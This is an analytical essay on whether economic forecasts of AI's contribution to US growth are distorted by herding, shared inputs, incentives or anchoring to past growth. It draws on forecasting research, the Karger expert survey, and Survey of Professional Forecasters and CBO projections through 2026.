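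*Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) reports that macroeconomic forecasters also mostly exaggerate their differences from the consensus. It applies the test to 226,851 growth forecasts for 45 countries from a monthly survey by Consensus Economics. For forecasts of the next calendar year, the score was significantly above one half, which indicates exaggeration, in 31 countries and significantly below it in five. The United States scored 0.535 for the next year and 0.551 for the current one. The effect is small, because if errors follow a bell curve, forecasters would score 0.551 by exaggerating their difference from the consensus by about an eighth of a standard deviation of the outcome.

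Rülke and colleagues also found that forecasters herded in crises, such as Russia's in 1998. This would make disagreement too small just when uncertainty is greatest. But their crisis measures explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, and their 2016 journal version is more cautious, reporting "some evidence for a reduced level of anti-herding" when uncertainty is high. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt tried a wide range of uncertainty measures on exchange-rate data up to 2024 and found that they made little difference.

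### How noise can look like both

In *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, Clements (2015) found that they do, except at the shortest horizon, where they herd. In *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, Clements (2018) gave a reason to doubt most findings of this kind, including the 2015 result.

The problem is *noise*, meaning any part of a forecast that does not make it more accurate. It could come from a poor model, a fixed belief about long-run growth or too much weight on one piece of news. Suppose a forecaster ignores other forecasters, but noise pushes one of her forecasts half a point too high. That forecast will probably be above both the consensus and the outcome, so Bernhardt's test counts it as exaggeration. Next quarter the noise is different, and her forecast drops back toward the others. A second common test, which checks whether people revise their forecasts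 toward the consensus, counts this as herding.

Clements ran both tests on forecasters in the SPF, and the results conflicted in the way noise would cause. For output growth, between 71% and 80% of forecasters scored above one half on Bernhardt's measure, depending on the horizon, while the revision test found herding in 34% to 59% of them. A third test, which noise alone does not bias, found herding or anti-herding in only 13% to 20%. Chance would produce about 5%, so a minority may be responding to the consensus, but forecasters with imperfect data about the economy would also produce positive results. Clements concluded that the evidence for herding or anti-herding is weak.

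*Do forecasters really care about consensus?* provides somewhat better evidence of anti-herding, from a survey of Israeli firms. The survey controlled what firms learned about the consensus, whereas many tests rely on a guess about whether forecasters know it, and a wrong guess can create false findings. The paper reports a significant tendency for firms to move away from the consensus, though the survey's design does not by itself rule out noise.

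Changes in research methods may also have shaped the literature's findings. Of the twenty earlier and contemporary studies Clements lists, six of the seven published up to 2003 reported some kind of herding, while nine of the thirteen published from 2009 on reported anti-herding, in which forecasters spread themselves out. The later studies appeared after Bernhardt's test, which noise biases toward finding anti-herding. It seems unlikely that forecasters changed so completely.

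### Why the test cannot yet settle the AI case

Bernhardt's test requires outcomes, and the outcome of a ten-year forecast made in 2024 won't be known until 2034. Nobody can observe AI's contribution to growth, so the test can never be applied to estimates of it. Even for total growth, a single outcome would not be enough. If growth in 2034 turns out higher than every forecast, none of the forecasts above the consensus were too high and all of those below it were too low. The score is then exactly one half, whether or not the forecasters followed one another. The test would need many rounds of long-range forecasts, which would take decades.

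The official forecasts are the clearest case of agreement, but the institutions could agree without following one another. As Rülke and colleagues stress, forecasters have the same economic data and similar techniques. Each institution's forecast is also usually the work of a team that has already settled its internal differences. The eight institutions' forecasts, which span 0.2 points, should therefore vary less than those of individual economists.

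Clements and colleagues note that anonymity may discourage strategic forecasting, because forecasters who can't be identified have no reputation to protect. The SPF's anonymous panel gave a median growth forecast of 2.1% for the next ten years, almost the same as the named institutions. This suggests that fear of standing out does not explain why the official forecasts stay near 2%, although some panelists may submit their employer's published number.

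Probability ranges might eventually provide a better test for herding. The theoretical paper *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* shows that experts who herd give central forecasts that are too similar and ranges that are too wide. The economists in the Karger survey fit this pattern, since their individual uncertainty was more than twice as large as the disagreement among them. But honest forecasters who allow for common shocks would produce the same pattern, so it is not evidence of herding.

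### Which estimates borrow from which

Economists who estimate AI's effects cite the numbers they reuse, so readers can see which inputs the estimates share. In Cunningham's summaries of fourteen estimates, the two main sources are Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the share of work affected by the saving on that work, and the early optimistic estimates of 2023.

Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adapted Acemoglu's formula to Europe and kept his values for the exposed share, the profitable share and the labour saving. They estimate a gain of about 1% over five years. Penn Wharton borrowed only the profitable share of 23%. Antonin Bergeaud, in a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), kept the formula but used GPT-4, a language model, to rate 16,937 work tasks. He estimated a gain of 2.9% over ten years for the euro area, four times Acemoglu's estimate for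 the United States.

Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and the illustration by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. This was the top of the range of estimates they reported, which started at 0.5. They then modelled how the gain would spread between industries and raise investment, and GDP came out almost 30% higher after ten years. Cunningham's table lists this result as 2.5 points a year, next to Goldman's 1.5, as if it were an independent and more optimistic opinion.

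| Estimate | Taken from earlier work | New | Points a year in Cunningham's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's formula and one of its four inputs | Three inputs, and a historical comparison | 0.68 to 1.3 |
| IMF | Acemoglu's formula and three inputs | European data, five-year horizon | 0.2 |
| ECB | Acemoglu's formula | Ratings of tasks by GPT-4 | 0.29 |
| Penn Wharton | The 23% profitable share | Exposed jobs, labour savings that grow over time | 0.15 |
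| BIS | A gain of 1.5 points a year | Model of how the gain spreads | 2.5 |

*The last column mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP.*

The IMF economists used a published number because they had nothing better, or because they wanted to compare their results with Acemoglu's. That isn't herding in the sense of the theories above, in which forecasters hold back private evidence. Forecasters who borrow a method can still disagree, as Aghion and Bunel did when they used the formula to argue against Acemoglu's answer.

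A shared wrong input, though, misleads a planner as much as herding does. If the 23% figure is too low, as Aghion and Bunel argued, so are the estimates by Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton, and a planner cannot detect the error from their rough agreement on 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. Anonymity might get a herding forecaster to reveal what she knows, but the only way to correct a shared bad input is to measure it again.

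### How much twelve related estimates are worth

Cunningham's table has twelve estimates, excluding the two take-off models. Averaging them would cancel most of their error if the errors were unrelated, but much less of it if they were correlated.

Suppose each of $n$ estimates has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

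$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

An average of $m$ *unrelated* estimates has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated estimates that would be just as informative:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twelve estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are about as informative as 1.6 independent estimates (12 divided by 7.6). If each estimate typically misses by 0.6 points, their average misses by about 0.48 points, compared with 0.17 if their errors were unrelated.

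| Correlation between errors | Twelve estimates are worth | Any number of estimates is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column follows because $m$ approaches $1/r$ as $n$ grows. At a correlation of 0.6, a thirteenth estimate of the same kind adds almost nothing. One estimate whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise the total from 1.6 to 2.6, if the planner gave it enough weight. This is a reason to group related forecasts before averaging them.

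The 0.6 is an illustration, since nobody can measure the correlation until there are errors to compare. In Lahiri and Sheng's formula, if all forecasters are equally accurate, $r$ is the share of the error variance that comes from common shocks. In the earlier invented example of a growth rate ten calm years ahead, disagreement made up 29% of the variance, so the correlation would be 0.71. For AI, 0.6 is not an extreme guess, because one surprise about the technology would move every estimate the same way. The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally good and equally related, which is plainly untrue of this list, so a planner should use it only for the rough size of the loss.

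Anti-herding harms the average forecast less than herding does. Forecasters who exaggerate in opposite directions make disagreement look too large, but their exaggerations mostly cancel in the average, while the error from herding toward a wrong number remains.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

Forecasters may also shade their numbers to suit an employer. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which the economist Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward whatever would benefit the forecaster's company. AI forecasters may face similar pressures. Banks sell advice and trading services, and a striking forecast is good marketing for both. AI companies need investors who believe that the technology will transform the economy. Academics have less money at stake, but they gain from papers that attract debate, which both very low and very high estimates can do.

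In Laster and colleagues' model, the consequences of being wrong restrain forecasters who want attention. That restraint is weak for AI forecasts, because forecasters get publicity on the day they publish, but nobody will be able to check their accuracy for ten years, if ever.

The comparison between groups by Karger and colleagues comes closest to testing these incentives. If working for an AI company made people expect much faster growth, its staff should have forecast much faster growth than academics, but they didn't. The median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% among economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and forecasts varied much less between groups than within them.

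This is good evidence that employers do not strongly shape what people say in a private survey, but much weaker evidence about what people publish. Few people from AI companies finished the survey, and those who did had no need to defend their forecasts to clients or investors. Public statements by company heads, such as Amodei's on unemployment, are far more dramatic. The gap could come from incentives, or from the modest views of the few employees with time for an eight-hour questionnaire.

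Nobody appears to have sorted the published AI estimates by employer, as Laster and colleagues did for Blue Chip. There are too few estimates for sorting them to prove much, and a first look shows no clear pattern. Goldman Sachs published 1.5 points a year, but the consultancy McKinsey, which also has an incentive to impress clients, published 0.1 to 0.6. The lowest figure in Cunningham's table, 0.07, and the second highest, 18, both came from academic economists.

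## Are AI growth forecasts tied too closely to past growth?

US GDP grew by 2.4% a year from 2020 to 2024, and the median economist in the Karger survey expected 2.5% a year from then until 2030. There may be good reasons to expect growth to continue much as before, but someone who started from the latest growth rate and adjusted it too little would have given the same answer.

Psychologists call this second habit *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked the subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

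Anchoring is much harder to identify in economic forecasts than in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Any influence the wheel has on answers about the United Nations is a mistake because its result is irrelevant, but past growth is evidence about future growth.

### Forecasts that move too slowly

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for anchoring in forecasts of monthly US figures such as retail sales and industrial production, from the early 1990s to 2006. (A finance journal published the paper in 2009.) They treated the average forecast $F$ as a mixture of two numbers:

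$$F = wE + (1-w)\bar A$$

$E$ is the best prediction from all the evidence, and $\bar A$ is the average of the last few months' figures. If $w$ is below one, the forecast is anchored to the recent past. Nobody can observe $E$, but the actual figure equals $E$ on average, so the average surprise is $E - F$. Rearranging the equation gives

$$E - F = \frac{1-w}{w}\,(F-\bar A)$$

Suppose retail sales have been flat, the evidence points to growth of 1%, and forecasters give that evidence a weight $w$ of 0.8 and recent growth the rest. They will forecast 0.8%, and actual growth will on average be 0.2 points higher, a quarter of the gap between the forecast and recent growth. Campbell and Sharpe found this kind of error across the releases they studied.

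Bond traders seem to have known about the anchoring bias. In the minutes around a data release, interest rates responded to the unpredictable part of the surprise but not to the part that anchoring had made predictable. Traders could learn to correct for the bias because they saw a new forecast and a new outcome every month. Readers of ten-year AI forecasts have no such record to learn from.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a different test in 1987, which uses successive forecasts of the same event, such as growth in a particular year. If a forecaster uses all the available information each time, only news can change the forecast. Nobody can predict news, so one revision should not help to predict the next. A forecast that rises from 2.0 to 2.3 to 2.5 to 2.6 suggests that the forecaster is taking in old news a little at a time. Nordhaus found that revisions to GDP forecasts were highly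 correlated in this way, and concluded that forecasters "hold on to their prior view too long".

Coibion and Gorodnichenko combined the two ideas in 2015 by testing whether revisions predict *errors*:

$$A - \bar F_t = c + \beta\,(\bar F_t - \bar F_{t-1}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $A$ is the outcome, $\bar F_t$ is the panel's current average forecast of it, and $\bar F_{t-1}$ is the average forecast of the same outcome one survey earlier. If $\beta$ is zero, the revision was about the right size. If $\beta$ is positive, the average moved in the right direction but covered only a share $1/(1+\beta)$ of the distance from the earlier forecast to the outcome. If $\beta$ is negative, the forecast overshot. For inflation forecasts in the SPF, the estimated $\beta$ is about 1.2, so the average forecast covered a little under half the distance.

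### Individuals who overreact and an average that lags

In 2020, Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasters and found that they typically overreact to news, even though the average forecast underreacts. The average forecast's underreaction therefore may not mean that forecasters are stubborn.

Both can happen at once when people have different information. Suppose everyone starts by forecasting 2% growth, but growth is heading for 4%. Each forecaster sees a private estimate that is right on average but whose typical error is as large as the typical change in growth. The best forecast is then halfway between 2% and the private estimate. If everyone forecasts this way, the individual errors cancel and the average forecast rises to 3%, one percentage point too low. Averaged over many such cases, $\beta$ is 1, even though each forecaster has used their own information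 correctly.

Now suppose everyone moves 60% of the way. Each person overreacts, and the regression for individuals gives a $\beta$ of about −0.17. The average forecast still reaches only 3.2%, and $\beta$ for the average is 0.67.

A slow-moving average forecast is weak evidence that individual forecasters are anchored to past growth. Once a panel's average starts to shift, though, planners have reason to expect it to move further in the same direction. How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the evidence is private, and many published AI estimates draw on the same few studies.

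### When a heavy weight on the past is correct

Campbell and Sharpe's $E$ is a prediction that already makes good use of the past. In practice a forecaster has to build it from a long-run trend and some new evidence that points elsewhere, such as a model of what AI will do. A sensible forecaster also averages these two, and the best weight on the new evidence is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

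where $\sigma_g$ is how far growth typically strays from its trend and $\sigma_e$ is the typical error of the new evidence. If growth hardly ever strays, or if the evidence is poor, most of the weight belongs on the trend.

In Campbell and Sharpe's data, the average forecast for core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months. Core inflation barely moved, so the repeated forecast may not be a sign of extreme anchoring. The forecast errors varied at least as much as inflation itself, so forecasting the same number every month would have been just as accurate.

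Suppose the trend for GDP growth is 2%, growth over several years typically differs from it by one percentage point, and a model of AI's effects is typically off by three points. Then the best weight to put on the model, $w^*$, is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the model predicts 5% growth, the best forecast is 2.3%. If it predicts 10%, the best forecast is only 2.8%.

The calculation assumes that growth deviates from its trend by about the same amount in every era. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a new era in which growth is typically 10%, give or take five percentage points. The model's prediction would then also be evidence about whether that era is coming.

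| The model predicts | Best forecast if growth always stays near trend | Best forecast with a 5% chance of a new era |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

*Invented figures. The forecasts are means.*

A prediction of 5% growth hardly changes the probability of a new era, so the trend keeps nearly all its weight in the forecast. A prediction of 10% growth raises that probability from 5% to about 41%. Two forecasters can read the same evidence, both reason correctly, and end up three percentage points apart because only one thought a new era was possible.

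Where the mean is 5.8%, the median is about 3.8%. The Karger survey asked forecasters for their medians, so a forecaster could give a modest number and still take the possibility of a take-off seriously.

### What the survey showed its respondents

Participants in the Karger survey received historical data with every forecasting question. For GDP, this was a graph of average growth over five-year periods, ending at 2.4%. Karger and colleagues say respondents may have "over-anchored" to these data, and give this as one possible reason the AI experts' forecasts were lower than some people in the industry predict.

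The written explanations show how much a starting point can matter. One superforecaster began with official projections from the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the OECD, and forecast growth of 1.8% a year up to 2030. Another, forecasting the late 2040s, began with 5.3%, the respondent's own calculation of average US growth from 1949 to 1969. (The true figure was probably lower, since Karger and colleagues put average growth from 1951 to 1973 at about 4.1%.) The respondent used 5.3% as the forecast for slow AI progress, then multiplied it by 1.5 and by 2 to get 8% and about 10% for the faster scenarios. Both forecasters started from a number and adjusted it, as Tversky and Kahneman described, although they chose their numbers for a reason.

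Professional forecasters work in a similar way. In a 2013 survey that Clements and colleagues cite, most panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters said they run a mathematical model and then adjust the result using their own judgement. Economists usually fit such models to past data, so the forecast reflects past trends before the panelists make any judgement about AI.

Other answers suggest that showing respondents a number did not by itself keep their forecasts close to it. Respondents were shown an estimate that AI had assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US working hours in late 2024, and the median economist forecast 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2050. For AI's share of electricity use, which the survey put at 1%, the forecasts were 4% and 8% for the same years. The economists moved far from the starting figure when the quantity was new and obviously growing, but stayed close when it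 had decades of fairly steady history, as they should under the formula for $w^*$.

In February 2026, part of the same research team put a shorter version of the questions to a different group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median economist there gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, yet the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both. This match probably doesn't reflect anchoring to past growth, because economists expect rapid progress to affect growth so little that ten more percentage points of probability should raise a forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

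### Why staying near the trend could be right

Past growth already reflects the effects of major new technologies. Electricity, cars and computers all spread during the period economists average over, and growth in rich countries stayed around 2% to 3% partly because such technologies kept arriving. AI may be the next one, in which case it will keep growth going without raising it much.

The respondents' most common argument was about how fast AI would spread. One economist wrote that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but still too slowly to change growth dramatically within five years. Another expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because most firms can rent it through the cloud without building much themselves.

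Information technology raised TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year in the late 1990s, according to a study that Karger and colleagues cite. The economists' forecasts imply that AI will add about half as much by 2030 and about the same by 2050. Anyone who thinks these forecasts are too low is predicting that AI will raise TFP growth more than computers and the internet did. That may happen, but the burden of argument is on those who predict it.

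The economists' 2.5% forecast implies that something will offset the slowdown likely to come from an ageing population and lower immigration. The two other long-range forecasts in Karger and colleagues' comparison are about a point lower, at 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s. Some of this gap is unrelated to fast AI progress, since the economists forecast 2.0% even if progress is slow.

### If AI automates research

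The base rate for growth comes from a time when people did the research. Earlier inventions helped researchers, but the number of researchers could grow only as fast as societies could train and pay them. If AI can do the research itself, this limit no longer applies.

Suppose research effort has grown by 4% a year and TFP has grown by 1% as a result. Extrapolating TFP growth gives a forecast of 1%. Extrapolating the four-to-one ratio from the same history gives 10%, if AI lets research effort grow by 40% a year. The 10% forecast is fragile because the ratio could get worse. One economist in the survey pointed out that AI may find ideas faster while the remaining problems get harder. New drugs and materials also need trials and factories, which software cannot speed up by the same factor.

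One surveyed economist expected AI's effect to be moderate except on innovation, where faster progress "would be a game changer". Another thought there was a substantial chance of a take-off between 2030 and 2050, driven mainly by more productive research, and gave 20% growth as the best case. A review by Trammell and Korinek, which Karger and colleagues summarise, covers models in which automated research and automated production reinforce each other and growth keeps accelerating.

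Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, forecast much faster growth. The blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) gives this forecast as 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11%. These figures come from the February panel, which asked about slightly different years from the main survey, where the median for superforecasters was 2.5%. Bayesian Investor attributes the gap partly to "anchoring too heavily on the most salient historical base rates", and predicts that many of the survey's forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten.

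The post's best argument is that AI could be adopted faster than electricity was. Electricity spread slowly because existing factories had to reorganise around it. If AI can found and run companies, new firms with few human employees could replace the old ones without waiting for them to change. The post also compares human-level AI to a rapid increase in population, which has always raised GDP. Both points are reasons to doubt the comparison with electricity, and few of the other respondents' published explanations address them.

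Growth of 32% a year is hard to accept. Over twenty years it would make the US economy about 260 times larger, while growth of 2.5% would make it 1.6 times larger. The post also represents one end of the panel, because its author gave higher odds of rapid progress than any other superforecaster. The post relies on base rates too, citing a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy has passed through a series of eras, each growing much faster than the one before. The growth rate has jumped over thousands of years but not in the last 75, and the survey's respondents mostly reasoned from the shorter record.

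### Hiding the chart from half the panel

Researchers could measure the historical chart's effect by asking everyone the same questions but showing the chart to a random half. Because the halves are chosen at random, any systematic difference between their answers must come from the chart.

The 69 economists in the Karger survey would be barely enough. If their forecasts for growth up to 2030 were as spread out as before, the experiment would reliably detect a difference between the two halves of the group only if it were at least about half a percentage point. Forecasts under rapid progress vary more, so the difference would have to be at least about 0.8 points. With the 295 members of the public who gave usable answers to this question, the experiment could detect a difference of about a quarter of a point, so it would make sense to try it on them first.

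Even if the first two groups gave similar forecasts, they could still be anchored to past growth, because economists know without seeing a chart that growth is usually 2% to 3%. A third group could see a chart that begins centuries earlier and includes the Industrial Revolution. If this group forecast much higher growth under rapid progress, that would mean the forecasts depend on which period of history people have in mind, and that the survey's designers had chosen one for them.

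The experiment would not show which group was closer to the truth, since people without a chart might be carried away by dramatic stories about AI. Some of the survey's questions could help, because their answers will be known within about a year. One asked for the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of 2026 and included a graph showing a confirmed figure of $10 billion from June 2025. If a new survey hid the charts from half its panel, researchers could compare the two halves' accuracy on questions like this one. However, accuracy in forecasting revenue a year ahead would be only weak evidence of who is right about growth in 2050.

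Nordhaus's test would be a useful addition because it doesn't require outcome data. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys its members every month for three years. If it repeatedly asks the same people about growth up to 2030, researchers can check whether one upward revision tends to follow another. They should check individuals as well as the average, since the average can lag even when every member responds sensibly to the news.

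## How have forecasts moved since 2023, and how did they move in the 1990s?

Since 1992, the SPF's panelists have forecast how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. During the internet boom, they raised their forecast only years after growth had picked up, and it peaked just before growth slowed. The productivity forecast has been rising again since 2023, though the panel's forecast of GDP growth has hardly changed.

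### A boom missing from the early statistics

The economist Kishor compared these forecasts with actual productivity growth in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* The median forecast stayed at 1.5% annual growth from 1992 to 1998. Over the decades those forecasts covered, productivity grew by 2.1% to 2.7% a year, so by the end an hour of work produced 6% to 12% more than the panel had expected.

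These seven forecasts all covered the boom years from 1998 to 2001, since the 1992 forecast ran to 2001 and the 1998 forecast ran to 2007. The unexpected boom was enough to make all seven too low, so they should not count as seven separate mistakes.

The panelists were also working from poor data. In February 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity had grown by 0.7% a year over the previous ten years and by 0.8% in 1996. Later revisions raised the 1996 figure to 2.7%, as statisticians got better data on hours worked, overhauled the national accounts in 1999 and began to count software as investment. They had previously treated a bank's new software much like its electricity, as an expense used up in producing something else, which adds nothing to GDP. Counting it as investment, like a new machine, raised measured output without changing hours worked, so measured productivity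 rose.

Part of the panel's error therefore came from measurement. Even a forecaster in 1997 who foresaw exactly how firms would use computers would have had to guess how statisticians would later count that use. The panel's 1.5% forecast was optimistic by the figures of the day, at about twice the published ten-year average, but extending those figures would have produced a less accurate forecast.

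The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, had the same problem. According to Kishor, it raised its ten-year projection of productivity growth from 1.15% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2001, once the revised data were available. The SPF median did not move until 2000, though the boom was well under way by 1995. The median reached 2.5% in 2004, as the boom was ending, and productivity growth then fell to 1.3%. After ten years of 1.3% growth, output per hour is 11% lower than after ten years of 2.5% growth.

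Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points. The same could happen with AI, especially if its first benefits come in services, where output is hard to measure. If a company's AI answers customers' questions better but the company charges the same price, GDP may not rise. Kishor also notes that enthusiasts for the "new economy" of the 1990s were years ahead of the data, and that not all their projections came true.

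### From 1.3% to 1.8%

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later, the SPF panel lowered its ten-year productivity forecast from 1.6% to 1.3% and its GDP forecast from 2.28% to 2.0%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). The productivity forecast then rose every year.

| First-quarter survey | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Width of middle half | Standard deviation | Answers | Median GDP growth |
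|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 19 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 23 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 20 | 2.1 |

*Forecasts for the next ten years, in percent a year. All columns except the last describe the productivity forecasts.*

The size of the increase depends on the starting year. The median rose by half a percentage point from 2023 to 2026, but more than half of that rise only made up for the fall in 2023. Compared with the last ten-year forecast before ChatGPT, made in early 2022, the median is up by 0.2 points and the GDP forecast is still slightly lower.

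From 2023 to 2025, the panel's upper and lower quartiles both rose by 0.4 points, so the gap between them did not change. In 2026 the gap widened, as the upper quartile rose by another 0.35 points, to 2.15%, and the lower quartile rose by only 0.05. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026) gives answers ranging from 0.8% to 3.0%.

The standard deviation, by contrast, was slightly larger in 2023 than in 2026, because a single forecast of 3.0% accounts for about half of the 2023 variance. The Philadelphia Fed also recorded a top answer of 3.0% in 2024, but nobody went above 2.1% in 2025. Without the highest answer in each survey, the standard deviations from 2023 to 2026 would be roughly 0.40, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.49, so the widening in 2026 does not depend on one optimist. However, it is based on few answers, because 17 of the 37 panelists left the question blank.

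The panel's median forecast for GDP growth over ten years stayed at 2.1% from 2025 to 2026, and in both years the middle half of the answers ran from 2.0% to 2.2%. With faster productivity growth and unchanged GDP growth, the medians imply that hours worked will grow by about 0.3% a year, down from 0.5% in the earlier forecast. This estimate is rough because 25 panelists forecast GDP and only 20 forecast productivity. But lower immigration and an ageing population are good reasons to expect slower growth in hours, which could keep a rise in expected productivity from showing up in GDP forecasts.

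Interest-rate forecasts are another check on how seriously the panelists take the extra productivity. Faster productivity growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), because new investment earns more and firms compete for funds. Kishor subtracts the panel's inflation forecast from its forecast for ten-year government bonds and finds that the expected real rate rose from about 1.0% in 2023 to 1.7% in 2026. All of that rise had happened by early 2025, when the panel already forecast 4.0% for bonds and 2.3% for inflation, so the latest increase in the productivity forecast came with no increase in the expected real rate. This is weak evidence that panelists don't expect AI to change the economy much, because government borrowing and monetary policy also affect interest rates. Before 2010, the panel's productivity and real-rate forecasts even tended to move in opposite directions,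 with a correlation of −0.54.

The panelists give a ten-year productivity forecast only in the first quarter, so the next one is due in early 2027. Their shorter forecasts have changed since the last one. The Philadelphia Fed reported that between the first and third quarters of 2026, the median forecast for GDP growth in 2029 rose from 1.9% to 2.4%, while the forecast for 2026 fell from 2.5% to 2.1%.

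### What other forecasters now include

CBO has begun to include AI in its projections. In January, CBO (2026) listed generative AI adoption among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, along with the effects of a 2025 tax and spending law on investment and the labour supply. In its ten-year outlook the following month, CBO estimated that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), a think-tank commentary. Between 1997 and 2001, CBO revised its productivity projection by about fifteen times as much.

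CBO (2026) forecasts total growth of 1.8% a year through 2036. Despite the AI boost, its growth forecasts for the years after 2026 are generally the same as in its January 2025 projections. CBO attributes this to slow growth in the labour supply, which offsets the faster productivity growth. The SPF panel's ten-year forecasts follow the same pattern.

The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* column that AEI cites. Ten years at 3.0% would make the economy about 12% larger than ten years at 1.8%. The difference between the two rates reflects views on taxes, tariffs and immigration as well as on AI. An administration also has a reason to prefer a high number, because faster growth shrinks the projected deficit.

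The OECD economists mostly raised the top of their range for AI's contribution to annual US labour productivity growth, from 0.9 percentage points in their 2024 estimate to 1.3 in their 2025 estimate. A range can widen because forecasters have added a more optimistic case, even if they still expect the same outcome.

Acemoglu said he would raise his low estimate if AI became better at making discoveries, and by late 2026 AI was solving difficult research problems. But his examples were new drugs and materials, which need trials and factories before they can raise GDP.

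The SPF median is hard to reconcile with the highest of the mainstream estimates. If AI added Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points to productivity growth in each of the next ten years, the panel's 1.8% would leave only 0.3% a year from everything else. Few panelists are likely to believe that, so most must expect AI's effect to be much smaller than Goldman's estimate or to come later. A later effect would be consistent with Goldman's estimate, because its ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI.

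### Higher odds of rapid progress, similar growth

Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the main survey by Karger and colleagues.

| Median economist's answer | Main survey | February panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow AI progress by 2030 | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| GDP growth up to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
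| 10th to 90th percentile for that growth | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.6% to 5.0% |
| GDP growth up to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth in the late 2040s | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% |

The February panel's economists gave the same central forecast for growth up to 2030 as those in the main survey, but they were less sure of it. The gap between their median 10th and 90th percentiles was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 in the main survey. For the late 2040s, the panel's central forecast was half a percentage point higher than the main survey's, but its range was about as wide.

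Different people answered the two surveys, so these differences are not revisions. Most of the economists on the panel are professors who work on AI, and they may have held these views all along. The main survey stayed open until the end of February, so opinion had little time to change between the two.

Measuring real revisions requires the same people to answer the same question twice. The panel answered a question about AI's importance by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. It used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, while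 the public's barely changed.

Three quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The average answer rose by a fifth of a level, which can't be converted into percentage points of growth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's most recent growth forecasts, from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. In February, the panel's median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was also 5%. The two questions cover different countries and years, but the answers give no sign that experts became more optimistic about growth in those four months.

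### AI's progress against the "rapid" scenario

The rapid scenario describes the end of 2030, so it has four years left to run. It covers research, programming and robots.

Research has moved fastest. By December 2026 AI was well past the slow scenario, and its work in parts of mathematics already resembled the rapid scenario, in which research that used to take years takes months or days. Research that depends on laboratories, patients or factories moves more slowly, because experiments take time however quickly AI produces ideas.

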